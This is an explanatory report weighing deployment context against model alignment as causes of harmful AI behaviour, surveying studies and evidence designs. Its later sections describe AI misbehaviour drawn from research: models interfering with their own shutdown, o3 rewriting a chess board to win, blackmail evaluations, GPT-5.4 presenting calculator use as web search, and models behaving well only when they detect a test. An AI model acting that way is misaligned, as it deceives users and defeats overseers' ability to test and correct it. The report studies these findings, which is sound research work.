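# Deployment Context or Model Alignment: What Explains Harmful AI Behaviour, and What Evidence Would Tell

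## The two explanations and the terms they use

AI systems sometimes do harm by giving dangerous advice, leaking data or deleting files that someone needed. People tend to explain such events in one of two ways. Some attribute the harm to the model, meaning the trained program at the core of the system, and the tendencies that training gave it. Others attribute it to the conditions of use, meaning the instructions someone wrote for the model, the software around it, the people who used it and the actions it had permission to take. Every incident involves both, so people on either side can usually find something that supports their explanation.

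*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary products that help clinicians make decisions. The first passes each question straight to a language model and returns the model's first response. The second wraps the same model in software that makes it ask for the patient's history, current medications and known allergies before it recommends anything. When a user asks about a drug interaction, the first product answers the question as put, while the second points out what information is missing and makes no recommendation until the user supplies it.

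Both products use the same weights, the numbers set during training that distinguish one model from another. They also share the same pre-training, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data, mostly text, and the same post-training, in which developers shape how it behaves, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones.

The difference is outside the weights. The second company might get its extra questions through a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the deployer gives the model before the conversation begins. Or it might use a scaffold, which is software around the model that splits up tasks, calls tools, stores memory or passes outputs from one model call to the next. The choice matters because an instruction to ask about allergies works only if the model follows it, whereas a program that withholds every recommendation until the allergy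 field has an entry works whatever the model does.

The integration surface is where a model interacts with the world. In this example it is a private chat, but it could be a public social network, an email account or a code repository. The user population consists of the people who use the deployed system, with their purposes and vulnerabilities. A hospital pharmacist who asks the first product the drug question probably already has the allergy list open, but a worried parent may not know that allergies matter. The same direct answer is therefore fine for the pharmacist but risky for the parent.

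Deployment context means everything outside the weights that affects the outcome: instructions, surrounding software, users, available actions and oversight. Vishwarupe and colleagues write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M stands for the weights, S for the scaffolding (in which they include the prompt, memory and tools) and C for the users, the task and the oversight. "Deployment context" here covers both S and C. The formula is neutral on the dispute because it doesn't specify how much B changes when M changes.

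### Alignment as a tendency across situations

In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define alignment as the propensity of a "model or system" to use its abilities in ways that fit people's intentions, values or norms. A propensity is how likely a model is to behave in a given way in a given kind of situation, as distinct from whether it can. For example, most current models could write an insulting reply to a customer, but their propensity to do so is how often they actually do.

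The words "or system" in that definition allow alignment to belong to the whole product. If it does, the second drug adviser is better aligned than the first, and it makes no sense to ask whether alignment or context explains the difference. Several writers use "alignment" this broadly. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish four levels of alignment, the highest of which includes the organisation's workflow and policies. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), a work on autonomous robots, uses "context alignment" to mean making acceptable whatever risk remains from a mismatch between a robot's capacities and its setting. These usages suit their purposes, but they include in "alignment" much of what the other side of the dispute calls context. This report uses "model alignment" more narrowly, to mean the degree to which a model's trained tendencies, across the situations it may meet, match what its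 developers and users legitimately intend.

"Across the situations" is the most important part of the definition, and psychology has had a similar debate. Situationists in moral psychology doubted that character traits explain much of what people do. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) recounts some of their evidence: pleasant smells such as cinnamon rolls seemed to make people more helpful, and the noise of a lawnmower seemed to make them less helpful. Critics either attacked the experiments or revised the idea of a trait to allow for situations.

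*Personas Are Not People* (2026) draws on one such revision, which treats a trait as a spread of momentary states around a stable level. In symbols, behaviour is Y = τ + s(X) + ε, where τ is the stable level, s(X) is the response to the situation X, and ε is noise. The paper then adds a person-specific term to s(X), because two people can respond differently to the same situation.

That last term is the important one for language models. How a model's output changes with the prompt depends on its weights. A model that refuses to give lethal doses to strangers, but gives them to anyone who claims to be a nurse, has a problem in how it responds to situations, and that problem came from training. So showing that behaviour shifts with context does not show that alignment is irrelevant. Vishwarupe and colleagues have some direct evidence of this. They ran three frontier models in four scaffolds,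 and coders blind to the scaffold scored 180 transcripts. A prompt telling the model to help users check its answers raised one model's score for such help to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. The effect of the context depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. It would therefore be odd to credit the first model's improvement to the prompt alone.

### Behaviour, action and harm

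"The AI did harm" combines three events that don't always occur together. Suppose the drug adviser outputs a dose ten times too high, the hospital's software sets a syringe pump to that dose, and the patient receives the overdose and falls ill. The output is the model's behaviour, the pump setting is an action of the system, and the patient's overdose and illness are the harm.

Context can affect each step. The system prompt, the scaffold and the user's input affect the model's behaviour. Permissions, filters and sign-offs affect whether that behaviour leads to an action. For example, a product that can only display text cannot set a pump. The nurse who looks at the number, the pump's rate limit, and the patient's size and health affect whether the action causes harm. The model's tendencies affect the first step, but they affect the later ones only to the extent that the system gives the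 model further chances to influence the outcome, such as by correcting its own error or talking the nurse out of her doubts.

Safety engineers call the middle of this chain a hazard. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, define a hazard as a situation which could give rise to harm, and give the example of a wrong dosage rate on a syringe pump. They also point out that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, who are protected by a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

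A wrong output does not always cause harm. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation. The forecasts are sometimes wrong, but crews have real-time measurements and training for sudden changes, so a bad forecast usually costs money and hurts nobody. Harm can also occur without a faulty output, as when someone uses facial recognition that works as designed to single out and persecute a group.

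When several things had to go wrong together to cause a harm, the blame probably can't be divided into shares. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes this point with Hurricane Katrina, in which nearly 1,400 people died. Afterwards, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system as if the broken levee had been the cause, although the storm, depleted public services and other decaying infrastructure also contributed to the deaths. Similarly, the overdose patient would have been fine if either the model had given the right dose or the nurse had caught the wrong one. Saying that the context explains 70 per cent of the harm has no clear meaning for that one patient, but it can have one across many cases, where one can compare how much outcomes vary with the model and with the context.

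### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that context explains harmful AI behaviour may mean any of three claims, each of which has a counterpart about alignment.

| Strength | Claim for context | Claim for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Context matters as well as alignment | Alignment matters as well as context |
| Comparative | Context explains more of the harm than differences in alignment do | Differences in alignment explain more of the harm than context does |
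| Exclusive | In a given context, alignment makes no difference | At a given level of alignment, context makes no difference |

The two weak claims are compatible, and hardly anyone denies either. The two exclusive claims are easy to test in principle because they are universal, so one clear counterexample is enough to refute either. A counterexample could be two models that do different amounts of harm in the same context, or one model that does different amounts in two contexts. Most of the disagreement is about the comparative claims, whose truth depends on which models and contexts are compared. Comparing near-identical models in very different settings will make context look decisive, while comparing very different models in one setting will make the differences between models look decisive.

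Something close to the exclusive claim holds in special cases. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Snover imagines a system that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Whatever the model inside is "thinking", the worst it can do is give the wrong label, because both outputs are harmless. If the labels were "malignant" and "benign" and the system were used in a cancer clinic, a model with only those two options could do grave damage by choosing wrongly. Restricting the outputs makes alignment irrelevant only where no permitted output can hurt anyone, and most of the work people want from AI agents doesn't meet that condition.

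Writers also shift between stronger and weaker versions of a claim. In *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), the section heading "Why Model-Level Safety Will Always Fail" sounds exclusive or nearly so, but the text below it makes the weak claim that failures "do not arise from misaligned loss functions alone". A few lines later, the paper lists cases, including biased hiring systems, and gives unregulated deployment as their cause. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, leans towards the comparative claim and uses a similar case, a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. Terren attributes this to past bias and a lack of oversight in deployment, and denies that it was a technical failure. But the tool learned the preference from past hiring decisions, so on the definitions above the tendency belonged to the model. Weak oversight then failed to stop it,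 so the example supports the weak claim for both explanations but does not support the comparative claim for either.

### Who holds these views, and what turns on them

The context side takes its slogan from *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an AI Snake Oil essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. Their argument is more careful than the title suggests, since they write mainly about misuse, allow some exceptions, and say outright that aligning models is not useless. Safety engineers such as Dobbe reach a similar conclusion from an older tradition, which treats safety as a property of a whole system in its surroundings and never of a component.

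A third group cares mostly about law. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, compares models to hammers. Perault's point is that the law punishes a person who hits someone with a hammer but does not restrict making hammers. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), likewise wants rules for high-risk applications such as healthcare and criminal justice rather than for development.

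Many alignment researchers reject the comparative claim, especially for very capable models. They worry that oversight and restrictions protect people only as long as the model does not work around them, and that whether it tries to depends on its trained tendencies. Ritchie makes a related argument about policy in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*: only developers can mitigate some harms, including models starting sexual conversations with children and models escaping human control. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way do not help.

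If deployment context explains more of the harm than model alignment does, an extra million dollars would probably do more good spent on permissions, monitoring and staff training than on post-training. This doesn't necessarily follow, though, because a factor can account for most of the harm and still be expensive to change.

Responsibility is also at stake, but it depends less directly on what caused the harm than the hammer comparison suggests. Dobbe puts great weight on context, yet holds that developers and deployers must answer for malfunctions they can foresee, because lay users cannot be expected to spot them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticise both of the usual approaches, regulating uses and regulating models. They argue that rules on uses can burden development just as heavily as rules on models, by putting customers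 off. Rules on models need a threshold, and thresholds become outdated. California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, from the same month, almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the large developers as companies.

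The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, lists misalignment among a model's propensities and puts tool access, human oversight and the number of users in a separate list of risk sources. It asks developers to test models before release under conditions that match the expected use, with equivalent scaffolding or tools. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that no certifier can foresee every context or a tool that does not exist yet, and proposes continuous evaluation in real use. If developers relied on that alone, some failures would be discovered only after they had affected someone.

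A test is also a context. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so even a test that faithfully copies the intended scaffold may not show how the model will behave for users. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is poorly aligned by the definition above, even if it scores well.

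## The argument that safety is not a property of the model

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their AI Snake Oil essay in 2024, much work on AI safety was about models. Companies paid for attempts to make their models misbehave before release, researchers tried to make alignment training harder to break, and policymakers looked for an amount of training computation above which a model would count as dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that all of this could achieve only so much. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

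1. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts about how someone uses it.
2. The model often cannot see those facts.
3. So, with a few exceptions, nobody can settle questions of safety by looking at the model alone, or by training the model to settle them.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful file or web page. Suppose a user asks a model for a short message telling a colleague that a deadline is today and that she should open the attached schedule. A project manager might send this message with a real schedule, and a thief might send the same message with a virus. Only the attachment is harmful, and the model never receives it. The model could therefore be sure of never writing a phishing email only if it refused to write emails at all.

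This holds however good the training is. A model's output depends on its weights, its input and some randomness, so if the manager and the thief type the same request, the model will help both with the same probability. Training can raise or lower that probability, but only for both at once. A more capable model could infer more from clues in the request, but the thief chooses which clues to include. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this problem from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. They think developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, whereas writing the requested email breaks none of the model's rules.

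### Why the argument works best for misuse

Disinformation raises the same problem. Even a model that refused every request for a falsehood would still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading framing afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

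They do allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Comparing harms and benefits, which the essay does not do, helps to explain where the exceptions fall. Let p be the share of people making a request who mean harm, h the damage each of them does with the model's help, and b the benefit to each honest user. Refusing everyone is the better policy when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × b. For emails, b is large and honest users vastly outnumber thieves, so the model should help. Sexual images of children have no legitimate benefit, so the model should refuse to make them for anyone.

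Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual intimate images of adults as an exception, then withdrew this after a reader pointed out that the model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to have models refuse all nudes, because society loses less from that than from a ban on emails. So a model can be a sensible place to put a safeguard even when it lacks the context. The missing context makes the safeguard crude, and whether a crude safeguard is worth having depends on p, h and b.

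This matters most for biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that to be sure of never helping a bioterrorist, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions, since most of what a bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary biology. But certainty is a very high standard, and refusing some questions can be justified without it. If one person in a million asking some narrow question means harm, and the damage would be ten million times the benefit to an honest user, then the model should refuse that question even though it can't tell who is asking.

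The argument is strongest for misuse because a malicious user has a reason to hide the relevant facts. In many other failures, the model already has those facts. For example, when an agent deletes files that its user told it to keep, the instruction is in its input. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument applies "less strongly" to many other failures, such as accidents and bias, which they don't analyse in full. They say that studying models makes sense when the problem is people relying too much on bad legal or medical advice.

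### From misuse to misalignment

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor took the view further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They divide the phishing attack into several steps: scanning social media, choosing targets, writing the messages and exploiting the accounts of people who fall for them. They say that none of these tasks is malicious in itself. That is hard to believe of the last one, but their main point still holds, which is that the overall plan may exist only in the attacker's code, which sends the model one innocent-looking task at a time.

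Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to fix this by telling the model more about its users. They argue that a model with wide access to personal data is itself a security risk and violates the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. They would rather put the main defences where attacks reach their targets, in email filters, web browsers and staff training. They still credit alignment with reducing harmful and biased outputs, helping to make language models commercially usable, and hindering casual attackers.

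The essay then extends its conclusion to misalignment, where it also places the primary defence downstream of the model. But the argument about missing facts doesn't carry over, because a misaligned model may have all the information it needs to tell that its user would object. McDermid and colleagues use "upstream" safety for concerns of this sort, such as a model's ability to evade human control. Researchers typically study these concerns apart from any particular application. Engineers assess "downstream" safety when they check a self-driving car against the road layout, speed limits and weather it will meet.

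So Narayanan and Kapoor need other reasons. They argue that organisations will not hand consequential decisions to a system until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them "as quickly as possible" would soon be switched off and redesigned. A model that behaved well during its trials and badly afterwards would pass this test, but they treat such deception as an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine a model's internals. However, redesigning a system that takes commands too literally and looking inside a model for deception are largely work on the model, so this part of their case relies on alignment research more than their conclusion suggests.

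By 2026 the emphasis had moved again. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that the danger of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Their precedent is automated bug-finding software, which has outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone could download it, and it became a core tool for defenders. They admit that earlier transitions in computer security were painful and expect this one to be rough for schools, hospitals and power grids. They also accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help for a while, though they say openly available models are only months behind. Their argument concerns the last step, from a model's behaviour to the harm that results. An attacker with the same help from the same model does more damage to a hospital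 that has not patched its software than to one that has.

### What the formula B = f(M, S, C) proves

Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford (2026) reach a similar conclusion with an argument that doesn't require a malicious user. It relies on the statistical concept of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable from some data if the data would be enough, in principle, to determine it. The two clinical products from the previous section contain the same model, M, but behave differently, so an evaluator could not tell which product was which by testing M. In general, the deployed behaviour, B, can be determined from M alone only if the scaffolding, S, and the setting, C, stay fixed or make no difference.

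To show that this matters in practice, they audited 16 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Two coders scored each benchmark on eight aspects of how people work with AI. None measured whether an answer helps the user check it, and 15 did not measure whether the user can steer how the model reaches it. A model could therefore score well on all 16 and still be used in a product that gives users no way to spot its mistakes.

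Vishwarupe and colleagues want claims about deployed systems to rest on evidence from the same level as the claims, though they don't conclude that model tests are useless. They address the objection that only model tests allow fair comparisons between laboratories, because every deployment is different. They propose testing models inside the same fixed scaffolds.

The argument is valid, but it proves less than people might think. Suppose a product's harmful answers per thousand are given by B = M + S, where M is anything from 0 to 100 depending on the model, and S is 0 or 1 depending on the scaffold. B is not identifiable from M, because someone who knows only M cannot work out B exactly. But they do know B to within one answer per thousand, and the choice of model matters up to a hundred times as much as the choice of scaffold. If the two ranges were swapped, the scaffold would matter up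 to a hundred times as much as the model, and the identifiability argument would be the same. The argument therefore shows that M isn't sufficient to determine B, but not that M matters less than S or C. One could equally use it to show that S and C are not sufficient without M.

In the example, a test of M alone still ranks the models correctly for any given scaffold, which may be all that a buyer wants to know. The ranking becomes unreliable when model and scaffold interact, so that a scaffold helps one model and not another. The Oxford paper's scaffold experiment suggests this can happen.

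The 2024 essay has a similar gap. If models often lack the relevant facts, they can't be the whole defence against misuse. But Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger recommendation, that the defences should "primarily" be outside the model. That may well be right, but it depends on how much each defence achieves and what its downsides are, which the premises about missing facts don't establish.

### The reply about where to intervene

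*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, published in May 2024 by a writer posting as Cullen, grants that the original essay makes important points but disagrees about where to intervene, which Cullen thinks depends on the case. Similarly, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling, but aims to help people compare the possible places to intervene, including data, models, applications and policies, rather than to choose one.

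This seems right but incomplete, and the 2024 essay already concedes some of it in its exceptions. But the best place to fix a problem may not be where it arose, so knowing which remedy works doesn't tell us whether the model or the context explains the harm. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models trained on behaviour that was appropriate in one context then misbehaved in others, in matters of gender equality, privacy and physical safety. The fault came from training. Adding general alignment data did little to fix it, while adding data aimed at the affected domain helped substantially. Putting examples in the prompt at the time of use also helped substantially, which means that a deployer could reduce the problem without changing the weights.

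### The dispositional reply

Another reply, central to the dispute, is about a model's dispositions, which are roughly its propensities. As the previous section noted, training shapes how a model responds to different contexts. Defenders of the alignment explanation can therefore say that a change in behaviour between contexts is no evidence against it, because the change just reveals more of the dispositions that training produced.

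There is some direct evidence that the effect of context on a model depends partly on how the model was trained. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) followed two model families, Llama and OLMo, through post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, consistently made the models favour supplied text that was short, fluent and similar in wording. A later stage, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected examples, changed these tendencies depending on how the preferred and rejected texts differed.

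An aligned model also should not behave the same way everywhere, but should respond to the right features of each situation. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) warns of "contextual blindness", in which a model is so robust that it ignores the difference between a routine act and an urgent necessity. The large models in that study often overreacted to particular wording, yet barely changed their judgements in scenarios where people changed theirs a lot.

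However, the reply covers only the model's behaviour, not the permissions and checks that decide whether that behaviour does harm. It also fails where the model never had the relevant information. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) distinguishes the actual context, c, from the system's estimate of it, ĉ, on which the system acts. Better training could not correct ĉ when a thief asks for a harmless-looking email, because the thief has withheld relevant information, but it could correct ĉ when a model overlooks an allergy that the patient mentioned two messages earlier.

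A more serious problem is that the reply can explain any behaviour. Whether a model behaves badly in one context or well in the next, a defender of the reply can say that training gave it a tendency to behave that way there. No record of behaviour could then count against the alignment explanation, so we can't use it to predict what a model will do next. The context explanation has the same problem, because when two models behave differently in what looks like the same setting, someone can always say that the prompt happened to suit one of them.

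Researchers can avoid this problem by naming the tendency before seeing the results, in terms that cover new cases. For example, the claim "This model defers to anyone who claims medical authority" implies that a self-described pharmacist will get the same dangerous answer as a self-described nurse, which could turn out to be false. Zare proposes a more elaborate test, in which researchers disturb a model's internal state for some time, stop, and see whether appropriate behaviour returns in contexts that do not repeat the original prompt. They would run the same procedure on a control system that behaves identically in ordinary evaluations but for a different reason, such as a prompt. If both recovered equally well, the test would have failed to distinguish a durable disposition from mere compliance. The test remains a proposal, but its results could contradict the researchers' hypothesis.

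### Situationism and character

The situationists and their critics had much the same argument about people. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, begins with a 1972 experiment in which researchers left a dime in the coin return of a public telephone for some callers. As each caller left the booth, a woman dropped a folder of papers nearby. Fourteen of the 16 callers who found a dime helped her, compared with one of the 25 who didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes a study with a similar result, in which 63 per cent of unhurried passers-by helped someone in apparent distress, but 10 per cent of those in a hurry did. It notes that some prominent findings in social psychology have failed to replicate, but treats the general claim that behaviour is sensitive to situations as well supported.

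Doris draws three conclusions. First, differences in behaviour across a population are due more to situations than to differences between people's dispositions, which is the human version of the comparative claim about context. Second, few people have robust traits, meaning traits that persist when circumstances push against them. Third, a single person's tendencies are usually a mixture of good and bad. Doris still accepts that people have "local" traits, such as reliably helping with dropped papers after finding a dime. Gilbert Harman, the other philosopher most associated with situationism, was blunter at first, but wrote in 2009 that social psychology does not show that there are no character traits.

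Critics reply that character consists of stable patterns of response. The psychologist Walter Mischel described such patterns as "if...then..." rules. A person might be anxious if under stress and outgoing if in company, and these rules could stay the same for years. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) recommends describing language models in the same way. In work with Yuichi Shoda, which *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) summarises, Mischel argued that behaviour varies systematically from one situation to another. Some defenders of virtue ethics add that good character requires variation, since a wise person fights on some occasions and runs away on others. The hurried passers-by were on their way to give a talk they had promised, and may have weighed that promise against stopping.

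But some of them never noticed the person in distress, and nobody would justify walking past the dropped papers by saying that the telephone had no dime in it. Doris also saw that a trait defined only by what someone would do in given conditions looks uninformative unless there is some further explanation behind it. Someone who helps only after finding a dime has a stable if-then pattern, but that pattern isn't compassion.

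A model whose moral choices depend on irrelevant details isn't well aligned, even if its responses follow a stable pattern.

### Moral choices after an irrelevant story

The dime experiment compared different callers, so it can't show what any one caller would have done in the other condition. Researchers can test the same language model in both conditions. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Andrew Shaw and colleagues assembled 60 distractors, half short stories and half images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant distractors. One pleasant story is about a quiet Saturday breakfast. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. The team left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from a duty.

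They placed each story before moral scenarios from an existing collection, joined the two with the word "Later", and recorded how likely the model was to choose each of two actions. In 687 of the scenarios, one action was clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that a model chose the right action in these 687 scenarios.

| Model | No story | Neutral story | Pleasant story | Unpleasant story |
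|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.5 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2 | 75.1 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.1 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.6 |

Most of Llama's striking 30-point fall has little to do with emotion. Neutral stories, such as one about brushing one's hair after a party, lowered its score by 21 points, and unpleasant stories lowered it by only another nine. Llama seems to cope badly with irrelevant text of any kind. For Gemma and GPT-4.1, the drop from no story to an unpleasant one was not statistically significant.

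These results support both context and the model as explanations. Adding a story made Llama much more likely to choose wrongly even though its weights hadn't changed, but switching to a different model with the same story made the problem almost disappear. Changing the context by telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant details didn't reliably help, and it made the effect larger for Gemma and Llama. That fits the dispositional reply, though it shows only that one instruction failed. Shaw and colleagues suggest keeping models away from troublesome contexts, for instance by cutting a case down to its core facts before asking a model to decide.

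GPT-4.1 looks immune in the table, but it was swayed in another test, in which the models judged 500 everyday situations involving other people, with the story placed in the system prompt. Its average probability of answering "It's wrong" was 55 per cent with no story, 61 per cent after a neutral one and 87 per cent after an unpleasant one. With longer dilemmas from an online forum, the models' verdicts still moved, but not in a consistent direction. The other three models are small, and all of these were multiple-choice questions about described situations, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current agent would do harm because of something irrelevant in its inbox. But they show that a model can look steady on one task and be easily swayed on another, so it is risky to infer a general tendency from a single test.

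## How to tell the two explanations apart

Shaw and colleagues ran the same four models on the same scenarios, with and without a story, so they could see the influence of both model and context. Most evidence about harmful AI behaviour is harder to interpret because it comes from tests of one model in one invented scenario, products whose behaviour changed overnight, or lists of incidents that people happened to report. The table gives the results that would favour each of the two comparative claims.

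| Evidence | If context explains more of the harm | If model alignment explains more of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| One model in different contexts | Harm changes a lot, and in a similar way for most models | Harm stays fairly steady when irrelevant details change |
| Different models in one context | Models do similar amounts of harm | Some models do far more harm than others of similar ability |
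| Every model in every context | Some contexts are bad for every model | Some models are bad in every context |
| Retraining, then testing in unfamiliar contexts | Harm falls little, or only in contexts like those in the training | Harm falls in unfamiliar contexts too |
| Sudden change in a live product | Harm jumps when the prompt, tools or users change | Harm jumps when the weights change |
| Incidents per use | Incidents cluster in certain kinds of deployment, whatever the model | Incidents cluster around certain models, whatever the deployment |

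### One model in different contexts

The simplest experiment gives one model two versions of a situation that differ in one respect. A large change in the harm rate shows that the context matters, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the model, because training determines how the model reacts to each context.

Researchers also have to change the right detail of a scenario. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses models that interfere with their own shutdown. Such a model might have a general tendency to preserve itself. Or it might interfere because carefully written text can easily push a language model into almost anything, which would have nothing to do with self-preservation. Removing the threat of replacement and leaving the rest of the scenario unchanged helps to separate these possibilities. If the model interferes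 just as often when nobody plans to replace it, it probably isn't protecting itself.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that many experiments on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, lack adequate controls. For example, researchers might tell a model to achieve its goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes avoids shutdown. The paper suggests testing the same conflict in a harmless scenario. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over dessert, the shutdown experiment shows only that models handle contradictory instructions inconsistently.

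Research on harmful AI behaviour has been compared to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for a chimp called Nim, but when he studied recordings of Nim's sessions, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted to see. People had credited Nim with behaviour that came partly from the context.

### Different models in one context

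The opposite experiment keeps the situation the same and changes the model. Summerfield and colleagues cite a test in which models played chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 8 per cent. Some of this large difference could be due to ability, since a model can cheat this way only if it works out how to edit the game's files.

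Tests like this use contexts that researchers invented, but Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used real ones in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model, removed identifying details, deleted the older model's last reply and had a newer model write a replacement. Automated graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

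The replays correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with the new model in 12 of the 13 cases where its real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven of the 13 right. Models also rarely recognise replays as tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified about 5 per cent of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with nearly 100 per cent of conversations from traditional tests.

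The project was meant to compare models, but it also found a large effect of context. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the software in the simulation and in the live product. So the model, with the same weights, seems to have misbehaved many times more often in the live product's software than in the simulation's. By contrast, they estimate that with perfectly matched software, using an older model's conversations would have made their predictions wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5.

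Replaying old conversations with any new model can also miss how that model would change its own context. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that people may use a more capable model differently. The earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, so if the new model would have calmed a distressed user by the third message, a replay that starts at the tenth won't show it. In preliminary experiments, though, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the predictions. The method also can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

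Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes a substitute that uses public ones. Predictions from the public data were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### Every model in every context

A crossed design, which runs every model in every context, can show whether models react the same way to a change of context and whether their ranking holds across contexts. A study that varies only the model or only the context can't show either.

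*Machine individuality* (2026) used this design to study how language models rate words. Its statistical analysis separated what the models' ratings had in common, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, and each model's distinctive reactions to particular words, which accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance on average. The same distinction matters for harmful behaviour, because a model that behaves slightly worse than others in every context needs a different remedy from one that behaves badly only in a particular context, for example when a user mentions a lawsuit.

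Averages across models can hide how individual models react to a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models run directly and in three scaffolds. On one test, the same scaffold made one model's answers worse and another's better.

### Retraining, live changes and incident counts

Models from two companies differ in ability, style and much else besides alignment, so comparing one model before and after retraining is a better test. If the retraining has corrected a general tendency to cause harm, the model should also do less harm in contexts unlike those it was trained on.

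Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports one training method that failed this test and another that passed. The first method trained the model on prompts very similar to an evaluation in which it could blackmail someone. This made blackmail much rarer but did not improve the model's results on a separate set of alignment tests. The second method used documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs behaving admirably. It improved alignment, although the training material looked nothing like the tests. The second result is evidence against the claim that context alone explains harmful behaviour, because the training changed the model's weights while the test situations stayed the same. The first result is harder to interpret, because the behaviour may depend heavily on context or the training may just have been too narrow. Anthropic also warns that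 narrow training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

Changes to live products provide natural experiments. If harm jumps on the day a company installs new weights and leaves the prompt and tools alone, the model is the likely explanation. If it jumps when someone edits the prompt and the weights stay the same, the context is the likely explanation. Either conclusion is more convincing if undoing the change makes the harm go away.

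Companies seldom change one thing at a time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that OpenAI staff saw while using a long-running model internally. OpenAI paused access, then improved the model's alignment, added monitoring and gave users more control before restoring it. If the failures became rarer afterwards, that alone would not show which change had helped. Williams and colleagues had a similar problem. They found that the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although the largest changes were between models. Taken at face value, the first finding supports the context explanation and the second supports the alignment explanation, but OpenAI was also updating its system prompts.

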